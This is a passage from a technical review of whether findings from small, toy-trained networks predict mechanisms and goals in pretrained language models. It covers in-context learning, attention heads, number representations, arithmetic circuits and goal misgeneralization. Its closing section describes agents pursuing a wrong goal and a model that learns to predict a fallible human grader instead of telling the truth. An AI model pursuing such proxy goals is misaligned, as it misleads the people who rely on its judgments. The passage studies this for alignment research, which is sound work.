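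Deeper networks do better than one step of gradient descent. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that ordinary transformers can also carry out a gradient step, and that more layers allow more steps. But when they trained transformers on regression with eight-dimensional inputs, the algorithm that matched best depended on depth. Gradient descent was the closest match only for one-layer networks, and even there the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated slope towards zero. Those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which finds the slope in the example directly, as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/(1² + 2²) = 2.

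When the researchers added noise to the data, large networks matched the generalising predictor from the earlier regression experiments. Probes trained on a large network recovered the sum $\sum_i x_iy_i$ around layer 7 and the fitted slopes around layer 12. Gradient descent and least squares can both use that sum, so we can't tell from it which one the network carries out.

### From regression to text

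These results support the claims that a transformer can represent gradient descent and that a very simple one learns it when trained on regression. The claim that language models pretrained on text learn in context by gradient descent needs separate evidence. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue that researchers had conflated these claims, and they test the last one mainly on LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

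Part of their case concerns the training data. In the toy experiments, every training sequence is a list of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks as the tests. Pretraining text isn't organised that way, so a language model has no comparable pressure to learn a procedure for regression.

Shen and colleagues also point out that if a model of LLaMA's size used von Oswald and colleagues' weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would have to be zero. LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because expressing the activations in different coordinates would fill those matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what the network computes. GPT-J's ability to learn from examples also stayed fairly constant over a stretch of pretraining while its weights kept changing, but this is weak evidence too,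 because many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

Their argument from order is stronger. One step of gradient descent on a batch of examples adds up a contribution from each, so swapping the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) changes nothing. Reordering the examples often changes a language model's answers, however. Order would also matter to gradient descent if it processed the examples one at a time, which Akyürek and colleagues' construction allows. But when Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions still varied more than those of a model fine-tuned with either of two common variants of gradient descent.

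The researchers then directly compared learning from a prompt with fine-tuning. They used four datasets, covering news topics, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another, with one to eight examples. LLaMA-7B either received the examples in its prompt or trained on them for 200 passes and then answered without them. Learning from the prompt was usually more accurate. The two methods' lists of the ten most likely next tokens also overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on sentiment. It needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%.

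This is good evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on its examples. It bears less on the toy hypothesis, in which the small fitted model exists only in the transformer's activations. Shen and colleagues tested an approximation of that hypothesis by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sub-model, and that a claim of equivalence for every task and every pretrained model may be too strong to be a fair target. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

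Defenders of the hypothesis can also adjust the algorithm. Shen and colleagues note that von Oswald and colleagues describe larger toy transformers as combining gradient descent with transformations of the data. Adding these transformations makes the hypothesis more plausible for language models, whose early layers certainly transform the data, but also harder to refute, since a suitable transformation could account for many failures.

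Architecture may matter too. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that running real gradient steps on a model's weights while it reads a document reduced the loss by 5–20% in models with standard attention, but by less than 1% in hybrid models that use linear attention. The paper attributes the smaller reduction to adaptation that the hybrid architecture already performs. In the regression example, a linear attention layer can keep a running total of each $x$ times its $y$, which is the quantity the gradient step needs. The hypothesis would therefore predict a small gain for these models, but the experiment didn't examine their mechanism, and a model could gain little from extra gradient steps for other reasons.

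A more direct test would give a pretrained model numerical regression problems and compare its answers with those of gradient descent. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes such a test on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But the results it reports for pretrained models come from a different task, in which GPT-4o-mini and Gemini classified points into two groups, so they are not evidence for or against the gradient-descent hypothesis.

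### Changing the labels or the reviews

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested the broader idea that pretraining gives a model some general learning algorithm, such as gradient descent. They compared this with the possibilities that the model only recognises a task it met in pretraining, or that it combines several such tasks into a new one. They used the open Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

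The researchers first replaced the labels in ordinary classification prompts with arbitrary words, so that a positive review might be labelled "lamp" and a negative one "river". Pretraining text almost certainly contains no such task. The 70-billion-parameter model scored near chance with a few examples but above 80% with more, and on two of the three datasets it eventually matched its score with normal labels. This is hard to explain if models only recognise tasks that appeared in pretraining.

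Li and colleagues next kept the labels and altered the reviews, roughly as if they were written in code. The task was still learnable in principle, since a simple classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50%, against 41% for guessing. Llama 2 stayed at or below chance however many examples it received. Li and colleagues argue that a general learning algorithm should handle altered labels and altered reviews about equally well.

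That argument works against an algorithm that learns from the raw words. But a model could convert each review into an internal representation of its meaning and then use gradient descent to connect the representation to a label. It would easily learn that positive reviews go with "lamp", and it would fail on coded reviews because its early layers couldn't extract their meaning. The experiment is also a rather weak test of learning ability, since even the simple classifier learned little from the coded reviews.

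In another experiment, the model only had to learn which word replaced which label, such as "lamp" for "positive". The experiment used 500 random mappings, and each prompt contained 32 examples, which always included the tested pair. A linear regression trained by gradient descent on the model's own word representations was almost perfect on every dataset. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored above 90% on the datasets with few classes but only 60% on DBPedia, which has many more.

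On DBPedia, the model's scores on different mappings didn't correlate with the regression's. That is weak evidence, because the regression scored close to 100% on nearly every mapping. The gap of about 40 points is better evidence, at least against the version of gradient descent that the researchers used.

Li and colleagues had more success with the idea that models combine familiar tasks. Llama 2 scored 96% on DBPedia when each label was replaced with a synonym and 85% when it was replaced with an antonym. How well the model learned a random mapping also predicted how well it classified reviews with those labels, although the correlations were modest (0.34 to 0.42). Llama-3.1-8B similarly answers questions about months by reusing ordinary addition and converting the result. Composition is the best supported of the three explanations, but it is not established, because Li and colleagues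 tested only one model family and describe their own definitions as incomplete.

### How far induction heads explain it

The random-mapping task looks ideal for an induction head. If "lamp" follows "positive" in one example, the head can copy "lamp" when "positive" appears again. Llama 2's difficulty with DBPedia therefore also counts against a strong claim about induction heads.

Researchers at Anthropic first found these heads in two-layer transformers with attention but no MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. The paper studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text. A large drop means that the model makes good use of the earlier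 text to predict later tokens.

In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose suddenly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs". Copying whatever followed the previous occurrence of a token would produce both changes.

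Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired the ability they had previously lacked, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models, the researchers could delete the heads as well, and in those without MLP layers this removed almost all in-context learning. They had no such deletions for their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

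| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grade for large models rests partly on their continuity with small ones, which showed a sudden rise of about the same size. Olsson and colleagues list the inference from small to large models as a separate argument and grade it only as "analogy". As an alternative explanation, they suggest that models may be learning to use several layers together when the rise occurs, which would make induction heads and other, unidentified mechanisms possible.

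Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the matching word when the model translated a sentence. Another helped sort pairs such as "June grape" and "blue pear" into four categories, directing about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. Both met the definition of an induction head because they also copied random sequences. These cases make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they cover only a few tasks.

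### Heads that carry the task

The prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" contains neither an earlier "fast" for an induction head to find nor the answer, "slow". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that the examples illustrate. Adding those outputs to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

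To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so the examples no longer taught the task, patched in the average, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. To find induction heads, they measured attention on repeated sequences of random tokens. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure in 12 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

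Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped, and in seven models the two groups had no heads in common. But a typical function-vector head still scored higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Deleting many induction heads will therefore also delete some that carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by deleting heads from one group while sparing the top heads of the other. They replaced each deleted head's output with its average, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, deleting induction heads reduced accuracy by about as much as deleting random heads. Deleting function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model,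 deleting either group reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on tasks of this kind but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They reduced this bias by testing on tasks they hadn't used to select the heads.

The earlier measure hid the difference because it measured another ability. Most text repeats names and phrases, so a model that copies well can have a much lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th even if it can't infer a task from examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss difference instead of accuracy, deleting induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and chosen the loss measure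 because it was more general, but that measure couldn't show which heads let a model learn a task from a few examples.

The order in which the heads develop suggests that they are connected. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads began to strengthen around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. In the Markov-chain experiments, by contrast, a circuit that formed early could prevent a rival from developing. Suppressing induction heads during pretraining would help distinguish these possibilities. If function-vector heads depend on induction, they should then form later or not at all.

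The mechanism from small models transfers, since induction heads exist in all these language models and appear early in training, but the claim about its purpose transfers much less well. Knowing which heads carry the task also doesn't explain how the model infers the task from the examples. It might still do so by something like gradient descent or by weighing the candidate tasks against each other.

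### Old tasks and new ones

Weighing candidate tasks is what the ideal predictors in the toy experiments do. Li and colleagues describe in-context learning in language models in similar terms:

$$p(r \mid d, p) \approx \sum_{\tau} \rho_\tau(r \mid p)\; p(\tau \mid d, p).$$

Here $d$ stands for the examples, $p$ for the new question and $r$ for the response. Each possible task $\tau$ gives the response a probability $\rho_\tau$, and the model averages these probabilities, weighting each one by how likely its task is given the prompt.

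Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that sentiment labels have their usual meaning rather than being swapped, and each example with a swapped label multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After five such examples the odds are about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024. After ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a swap. To fit a Bayesian account to a language model, a researcher would use short prompts to estimate the initial odds and how much each example shifts them, then check whether the same estimates predict the model's answers to longer prompts.

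The label experiments test the Bayesian description qualitatively. Llama 2 gradually learned to label positive reviews "lamp" as the examples accumulated. A Bayesian observer that considered only tasks from pretraining, which would be a memorising predictor, shouldn't learn this. So if the Bayesian description is right, the candidate tasks must include some that never occurred in the training data, perhaps because the model can build them from familiar ones.

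*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to the toy question of which predictor training selects. The study used eight datasets for classifying sentiment or topic and swapped the labels on the examples in the prompt, for instance by labelling positive texts "negative". Given a new positive text, a model that relied on patterns from pretraining would answer "positive", whereas one that learned from the prompt would answer "negative". During pretraining, models often switched back and forth between these two behaviours. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, small models consistently kept the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones often followed the examples.

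Frequent switching and better generalisation in large models are not what the toy experiments would suggest. For a fixed set of tasks, the loss-complexity formula of Wurgaft and colleagues allows only one switch during training, from generalising to memorising, and their wider networks memorised more. But pretraining doesn't match the formula's assumptions, since text contains an unknown number of tasks and some are far more common than others. The evidence for the size effect also comes from only one dataset, IMDB.

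The toy-task distinction between memorising and generalising becomes unclear in a language model. Classifying reviews with swapped labels may look like a new task, but a model could solve it by classifying the review and then giving the opposite word, two skills it learned in pretraining. Whether this counts as memorising or generalising depends on whether the list of training tasks includes combinations of those tasks.

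Fitting a Bayesian account to a language model's answers tests only how the trained model weighs the evidence in a prompt. A good fit would let researchers forecast numerically how that model responds to more examples, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism or show that the toy selection rule applies to language models. To show that it does, researchers would have to pretrain models on text with different numbers of tasks and find that the balance between memorising and generalising shifts in the predicted direction.

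## What changes the choice between a toy run and pretraining

Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary decimal numbers, although the toy results suggested that it would rotate a twelve-month circle. The difference could come from the other sums in its training text, its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), its architecture, its optimiser or the circuits it already had. A toy run differs from pretraining in all of these at once, so comparing the two can't show which one mattered. To find out, researchers have to change one condition and hold the others fixed. This is feasible with models of a few hundred million parameters, which learn from ordinary text but are far smaller than frontier models.

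### Spikes without structure

Of the toy findings, the representation of numbers seemed to transfer best. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one common kind of evidence for it is weak. The paper studied *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before a model's first layer. The Llama 3 tokeniser has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. If some property of those thousand embeddings repeats every ten numbers, their Fourier spectrum has a spike at period 10.

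Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system the researchers examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and GloVe, an older method for turning words into lists of numbers. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 or 199.

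A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding, or more generally its remainder when divided by $T$. The researchers scored the probes with

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

written as a percentage, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters or less on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At period 10 the transformer scored 85, which means that the probe got the last digit right about 87% of the time. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance, even though it had more spectral power at period 10 than the transformer.

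To see how this can happen, let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all $N$ embeddings. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and at the shorter periods that fit into it a whole number of times, then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The power depends only on how far apart the group averages are, but a probe also needs the numbers within each group to be close together.

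Suppose an embedding is a single value, equal to the last digit plus $B$ times the number of complete tens. If $B$ is 0.001, then 12 becomes 2.001 and 572 becomes 2.057. All the numbers ending in 2 lie between 2 and 2.1, so a probe can easily pick them out. If $B$ is 10, each value is just the number itself, and the numbers ending in 2 are scattered along the whole line. A linear classifier can then get at most 10.9% of last digits right, against 10% for guessing. The spectral power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing $B$ moves the average for every last digit by the same amount. The LSTM's embeddings similarly vary so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups overlap.

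Fu and colleagues use this result to criticise studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra, including the modular addition work of Nanda and colleagues. The criticism applies only to the evidence from spectra, and both the modular addition work and the study of GPT-J's number helix also relied on interventions.

### What the text has to contain

The researchers then altered the numbers in the training text, or restricted how much of the text the transformer could see at once. The spikes survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

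| Change to the training | Probe score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

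Swapping keeps realistic runs of numbers but separates them from their surrounding words, so a price might end up where a page number was. The large drop in score suggests that the surrounding words provide much of the signal. Seeing other numbers and having a longer context also help.

A toy dataset of sums has no surrounding words, so a toy adder and a language model can develop similar representations for different reasons. Fu and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. During pretraining, the spikes and the probe scores also rose smoothly, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

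Usable structure in the embeddings may help later learning. When the researchers fine-tuned two of these models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one pretrained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text with random numbers. But randomizing the numbers also removes everything else they could teach about quantities, so the embeddings may not be the only reason.

### Architecture and optimiser

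*Residual connections* let each layer add its output to a running total, as a transformer's layers do. Adding them to the LSTM raised its score from chance to 39 at period 10 and to 85 at period 2, so this one architectural change produced much of the missing structure with the same training text. Depth doesn't seem to explain the LSTM's original failure, since a version with four layers did no better than one with twelve.

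The effect of the optimiser depended on the architecture. The transformer scored 85 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72 with AdamW, a standard one. Mamba-2, a modern recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW, scoring 80 compared with 77 for Muon.

### One token or several

To isolate the effect of arithmetic, Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on addition alone. In one version, both inputs and the total were at most 999, so each was a single token. As in the 7 + 5 example, several rules fit the training data equally well: ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111.

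The researchers trained this version twice with each optimiser, and the four runs didn't learn a common representation. With Muon, the spectral peaks fell at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to generalise to new sums, while the other never did. Probes for all the remainders stayed near chance. The outcome therefore depended on the random seed as well as the optimiser.

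In the other version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokeniser split them into blocks of three. To add 123,456 and 200,700, the network has to produce the tokens 324 and 156. The last blocks, 456 and 700, add up to 1,156, so the network must output 156 and carry 1. In general, each block of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i+b_i+\gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. Splitting the numbers turns ordinary addition into a series of modular problems. These networks used the same embeddings for input and output, so the need to produce the right block also shaped how they represented numbers. All the runs developed clear spikes and near-perfect probe scores at periods 2, 5 and 10.

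Nine-digit addition differs from three-digit addition in more than its tokens, but another experiment changed only the tokeniser and kept the task fixed at six-digit addition. The network developed the usual spikes and probe scores when the tokeniser split numbers into blocks of three digits, but developed neither when most numbers had a single token.

The base in which numbers are written also matters. Training on sums in base 15 produced usable structure at periods 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), and 16 doesn't. If so, modular subproblems produce usable structure only when the modulus splits this way.

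In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, probes for a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 were near perfect. For division by 3, 7 and 9, GPT-2 scored near chance, as the 300-million-parameter models had. But Llama-3-8B scored almost 100 for division by 3, and DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the eight, scored 84 for division by 7 and 92 for division by 9. These scores come from probes of the embeddings, without interventions, so they don't show how the larger models add.

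### Skills borrowed from other tasks

A pretrained model also starts a new task with circuits it built for earlier ones. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple version of this with six-layer transformers trained from random weights. The main task was to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse, so that 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 75 + 86 = 521. Networks trained only on this task failed on longer numbers.

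The researchers then mixed in a related task with numbers of up to 32 digits. In one experiment this was subtraction, and in another it was two parts of addition: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries fall. With either mixture, some networks could also add numbers well beyond 16 digits, often up to the length of the related task. A task that only copied the first number gave no such benefit, so training on longer inputs wasn't enough by itself. The researchers found similar transfer between string tasks and between maze tasks.

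Transfer varied widely among five networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Cai and colleagues also measured how much each attention head contributed to each task. Transfer was usually better when the two tasks relied more on the same heads. This fits the idea that the network reuses a circuit from the related task for the main one, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't block the sharing to see whether transfer disappeared.

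Pretraining on ordinary text had a comparable effect. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters, on reversed addition and on finding the shortest path through a maze. They started from checkpoints saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining. The later the checkpoint, the better the fine-tuned model handled longer inputs. The model had almost no ability to do reversed addition before fine-tuning, and the tokens for places in the maze were new to it, so it hadn't already learned these tasks.

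The fine-tuning task stayed the same and only the earlier training changed, so a toy run from random weights would have wrongly predicted how a pretrained model generalises. But the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, not its content, so we can't tell from it which part of the text helped. The researchers also didn't identify the algorithms that the fine-tuned models used. If later training can also draw on personas inherited from pretraining, toy runs from random weights could mispredict dispositions for the same reason.

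### Off-by-one addition

Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model can follow ordinary arithmetic and answer 6, or follow the examples and answer 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All of them added the extra 1 at least some of the time, and they improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The off-by-one answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

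In Gemma-2 9B, the researchers traced the extra step to a circuit that resembles an induction head. Early layers compute the ordinary sum. At each answer in the examples, one group of attention heads attends to the preceding equals sign and seems to record that the answer was 1 higher than expected. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this and shifts the new answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time.

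The same six heads also contributed to other tasks, including a cipher that shifts each letter two places along the alphabet, multiple-choice questions whose answers shift by one letter, and addition in base 8. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50, whereas ordinary addition gives 48. The model had to correct the ordinary total only when the last digits added up to 8 or more, and it usually left those totals uncorrected. The reused circuit seems able to apply a shift, but not to learn reliably when the shift is needed.

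Ye and colleagues also tried to reproduce off-by-one addition in three-layer transformers trained from scratch on sums with five examples in each prompt. The table gives their accuracy on three versions of the task:

| Training data | Ordinary addition | Off by one | Off by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition only | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Half ordinary, half off by one | 54% | 42% | 2% |
| Half ordinary, half off by two | 16% | 76% | 11% |

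In the second row, the network had been trained on both tasks but still couldn't identify from the examples which one the prompt required. In the third row, it mostly gave the number halfway between the answers for its two training tasks, whatever the examples showed. This would look like a success to anyone who tested only off-by-one addition.

Neither ideal predictor from the regression experiments describes these networks. A single example reveals the offset, so both the memorising and the generalising predictor would have chosen correctly between the two tasks in training.

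One explanation is that the pretrained models already had induction-like circuits to adapt, while the small networks had to learn everything from the sums. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two kinds of model also differ in size and most other respects. The researchers call the study small and preliminary, and adding layers or changing the mixture didn't help. A more direct test would be to train a small transformer on repeated text until it formed induction heads, then train it on the sums.

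### An order of learning that persisted

Some toy findings persist at scale. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1,740. People start with the units, because carries pass from right to left. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. They kept this order even when they had to write the answer backwards, which should have favoured starting with the units.

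The explanation concerns how much one digit reveals about another. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so that digit alone helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer. If one of them ends in 9, the last digit of the total is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, because the other three numbers are random. In the notation of information theory, let $a_1$ be the first digit of an input, $e_0$ the thousands digit of the answer, and $a_i$ and $e_i$ the digits in a lower column $i$. Then

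$$I(a_1;e_0)>0, \qquad I(a_i;e_i\mid c_{i-1})>0,$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells about another and $c_{i-1}$ is the carry out of column $i$. The units and tens digits become informative only when combined with knowledge of a carry. A network that has partly learned the higher digits may have that knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit of the answers with a random one. With answers written backwards, the networks failed to learn any of the other digits. They also failed when the researchers left the answers correct but stopped training on the thousands digit, so noise in the labels wasn't the main cause. The dependence is weaker when answers are written in the usual order. With a random hundreds digit, the networks still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long.

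Networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters learned the digits in the same order. So did Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters, when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same sums. This is good evidence that a rule about the order of learning can hold in a larger network and after pretraining on text, though a billion parameters is far from the frontier. The rule probably held because it depends on statistics of the sums, which were the same in every run. Pythia may have learned arithmetic in a different order during pretraining, since sums in ordinary text are neither random nor uniform.

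Even small networks don't always learn digits in this order. When multiplying by a single digit, they learned the answer from both ends towards the middle. With two other position encodings, they still learned the higher digits of a sum first but hadn't learned the units after more than two million steps. The result also concerns the order in which skills appear, and two networks could follow the same order but end up with different algorithms.

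Zhao and colleagues looked for related weaknesses in ten open language models by putting more clauses in word problems, which gave the models more numbers to add. Accuracy fell as the problems got longer, and the models often left out a number or counted one twice. The researchers say this doesn't prove that the models share the small networks' mechanisms. Many other mechanisms could produce the same mistakes.

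### Toy models as a method

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now favours working on real models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for doing this and measuring progress with *proxy tasks*, which have checkable results and stand in for the safety problem researchers ultimately care about. For example, one team might train a model to keep a secret, and another might try to uncover it.

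Part of their case is that a proxy task lets researchers find out when an appealing explanation of a network is wrong. They also argue that current models already show safety-relevant behaviour that researchers can study directly, and that attempts to reverse-engineer networks completely have made less progress than they had hoped.

The results on off-by-one addition support this view. The small networks never learned the behaviour, so studying them would not have led anyone to the circuit in Gemma-2 9B. Worse, researchers could have analysed the network that scored 76% in the belief that it inferred the rule from the prompt, when it was averaging two tasks. Researchers also found Llama's method for adding months by examining the pretrained model itself.

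The case for toy models is that a theory can fail most clearly in a controlled setting. Ye and colleagues, who mostly study pretrained models, say that training small ones gives precise control over the data and a better chance of isolating a circuit. If a theory predicts that lower digits depend on higher ones, researchers can randomise the thousands digit and retrain. Nobody can do this for every sum in a frontier model's pretraining text. When a prediction fails in a large model, the theory's defenders can also blame any of the many conditions that differ, as they can with the gradient-descent account of in-context learning.

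The number study is a strong example for this side. All eight pretrained language models that Fu and colleagues probed had both spikes and usable structure at periods 2, 5 and 10. An LSTM trained on the same text as the transformer had spikes without the usable structure, so a spike does not imply the structure. Someone who looked only at the eight pretrained models could reasonably have concluded that it does.

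A proxy task can show that a method reveals something useful about an existing model, which may be all a developer needs before releasing it. But forecasting goals requires knowing what another training run would have produced, and a proxy task doesn't show that.

The most informative experiments here use models small enough to retrain, but with real text or real pretrained weights, and change one condition at a time. However, the effect of one condition can depend on another. Muon clearly outperformed AdamW in the transformer but had no advantage in Mamba-2, so measuring the optimiser's effect in one architecture wouldn't have predicted its effect in the other. A frontier developer changes the data, architecture and optimiser together, so a forecast built from separate experiments would have to assume that their effects combine in a simple way.

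## Whether goals are selected as algorithms are

Even if researchers could predict exactly which algorithm any training run would produce, this would help them forecast goals only if training selects goals the same way it selects algorithms (premise 3). The best-known test case is an agent that learned to play a simple video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned reward. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

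"Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the training levels equally well, just as two kinds of addition fit the pairs that sum to 9 or less. But it isn't obvious whether training selected a goal or only a disposition. If the agent has the goal of reaching the end, it should go left in a mirrored level, where the end is on the left. If it only has a disposition to move right, it should move away from the end. The algorithm is the procedure that turns pixels into moves. It might detect nearby obstacles and jump over them, and otherwise move right.

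Langosco and colleagues compared two similar explanations, that the agent moves right and that it heads for the tall wall at the end. Their results favoured moving right. They call this a goal, although a tendency to move in one direction wherever it leads is closer to a disposition. The agents also had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Only the critic learned to associate reward with a location, so even this small system had no single substitute for the coin.

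Success rates alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. The agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

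### When reward cannot separate two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of the ambiguity in the coin levels. Let $\mathcal M^*$ be the environment, $\mathcal S$ the set of conditions that training covers, $U$ the goal that training rewards and $\tilde U$ some other goal. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if the same policies are best for both under every condition in $\mathcal S$:

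$$\arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*_\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*_\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for all }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

In the original coin experiment, $\mathcal S$ contained only levels with the coin at the end, so the best route to the coin was also the best route to the end. Adding a single level with the coin on a side path would have given the two goals different best routes in that level.

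Friedl and colleagues then consider two goals, $U$ and $\tilde U$, where every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ under some condition outside training does very poorly by $U$. They prove that if training is ambiguous between two such goals, and could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal under that condition.

The proof excludes inductive bias by design, but a forecast would have to account for it. One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments shows such a bias. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something in the architecture or training method.

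The same ambiguity affects training an AI system to be honest. Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two lead to different answers later, when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

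If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and the model can learn their pattern, predicting the engineer earns more reward than telling the truth. Reward does distinguish between the two goals in this case, but the wrong one earns more. Friedl and colleagues prove that every optimal agent will then predict the engineer.

### How often the goals have to come apart

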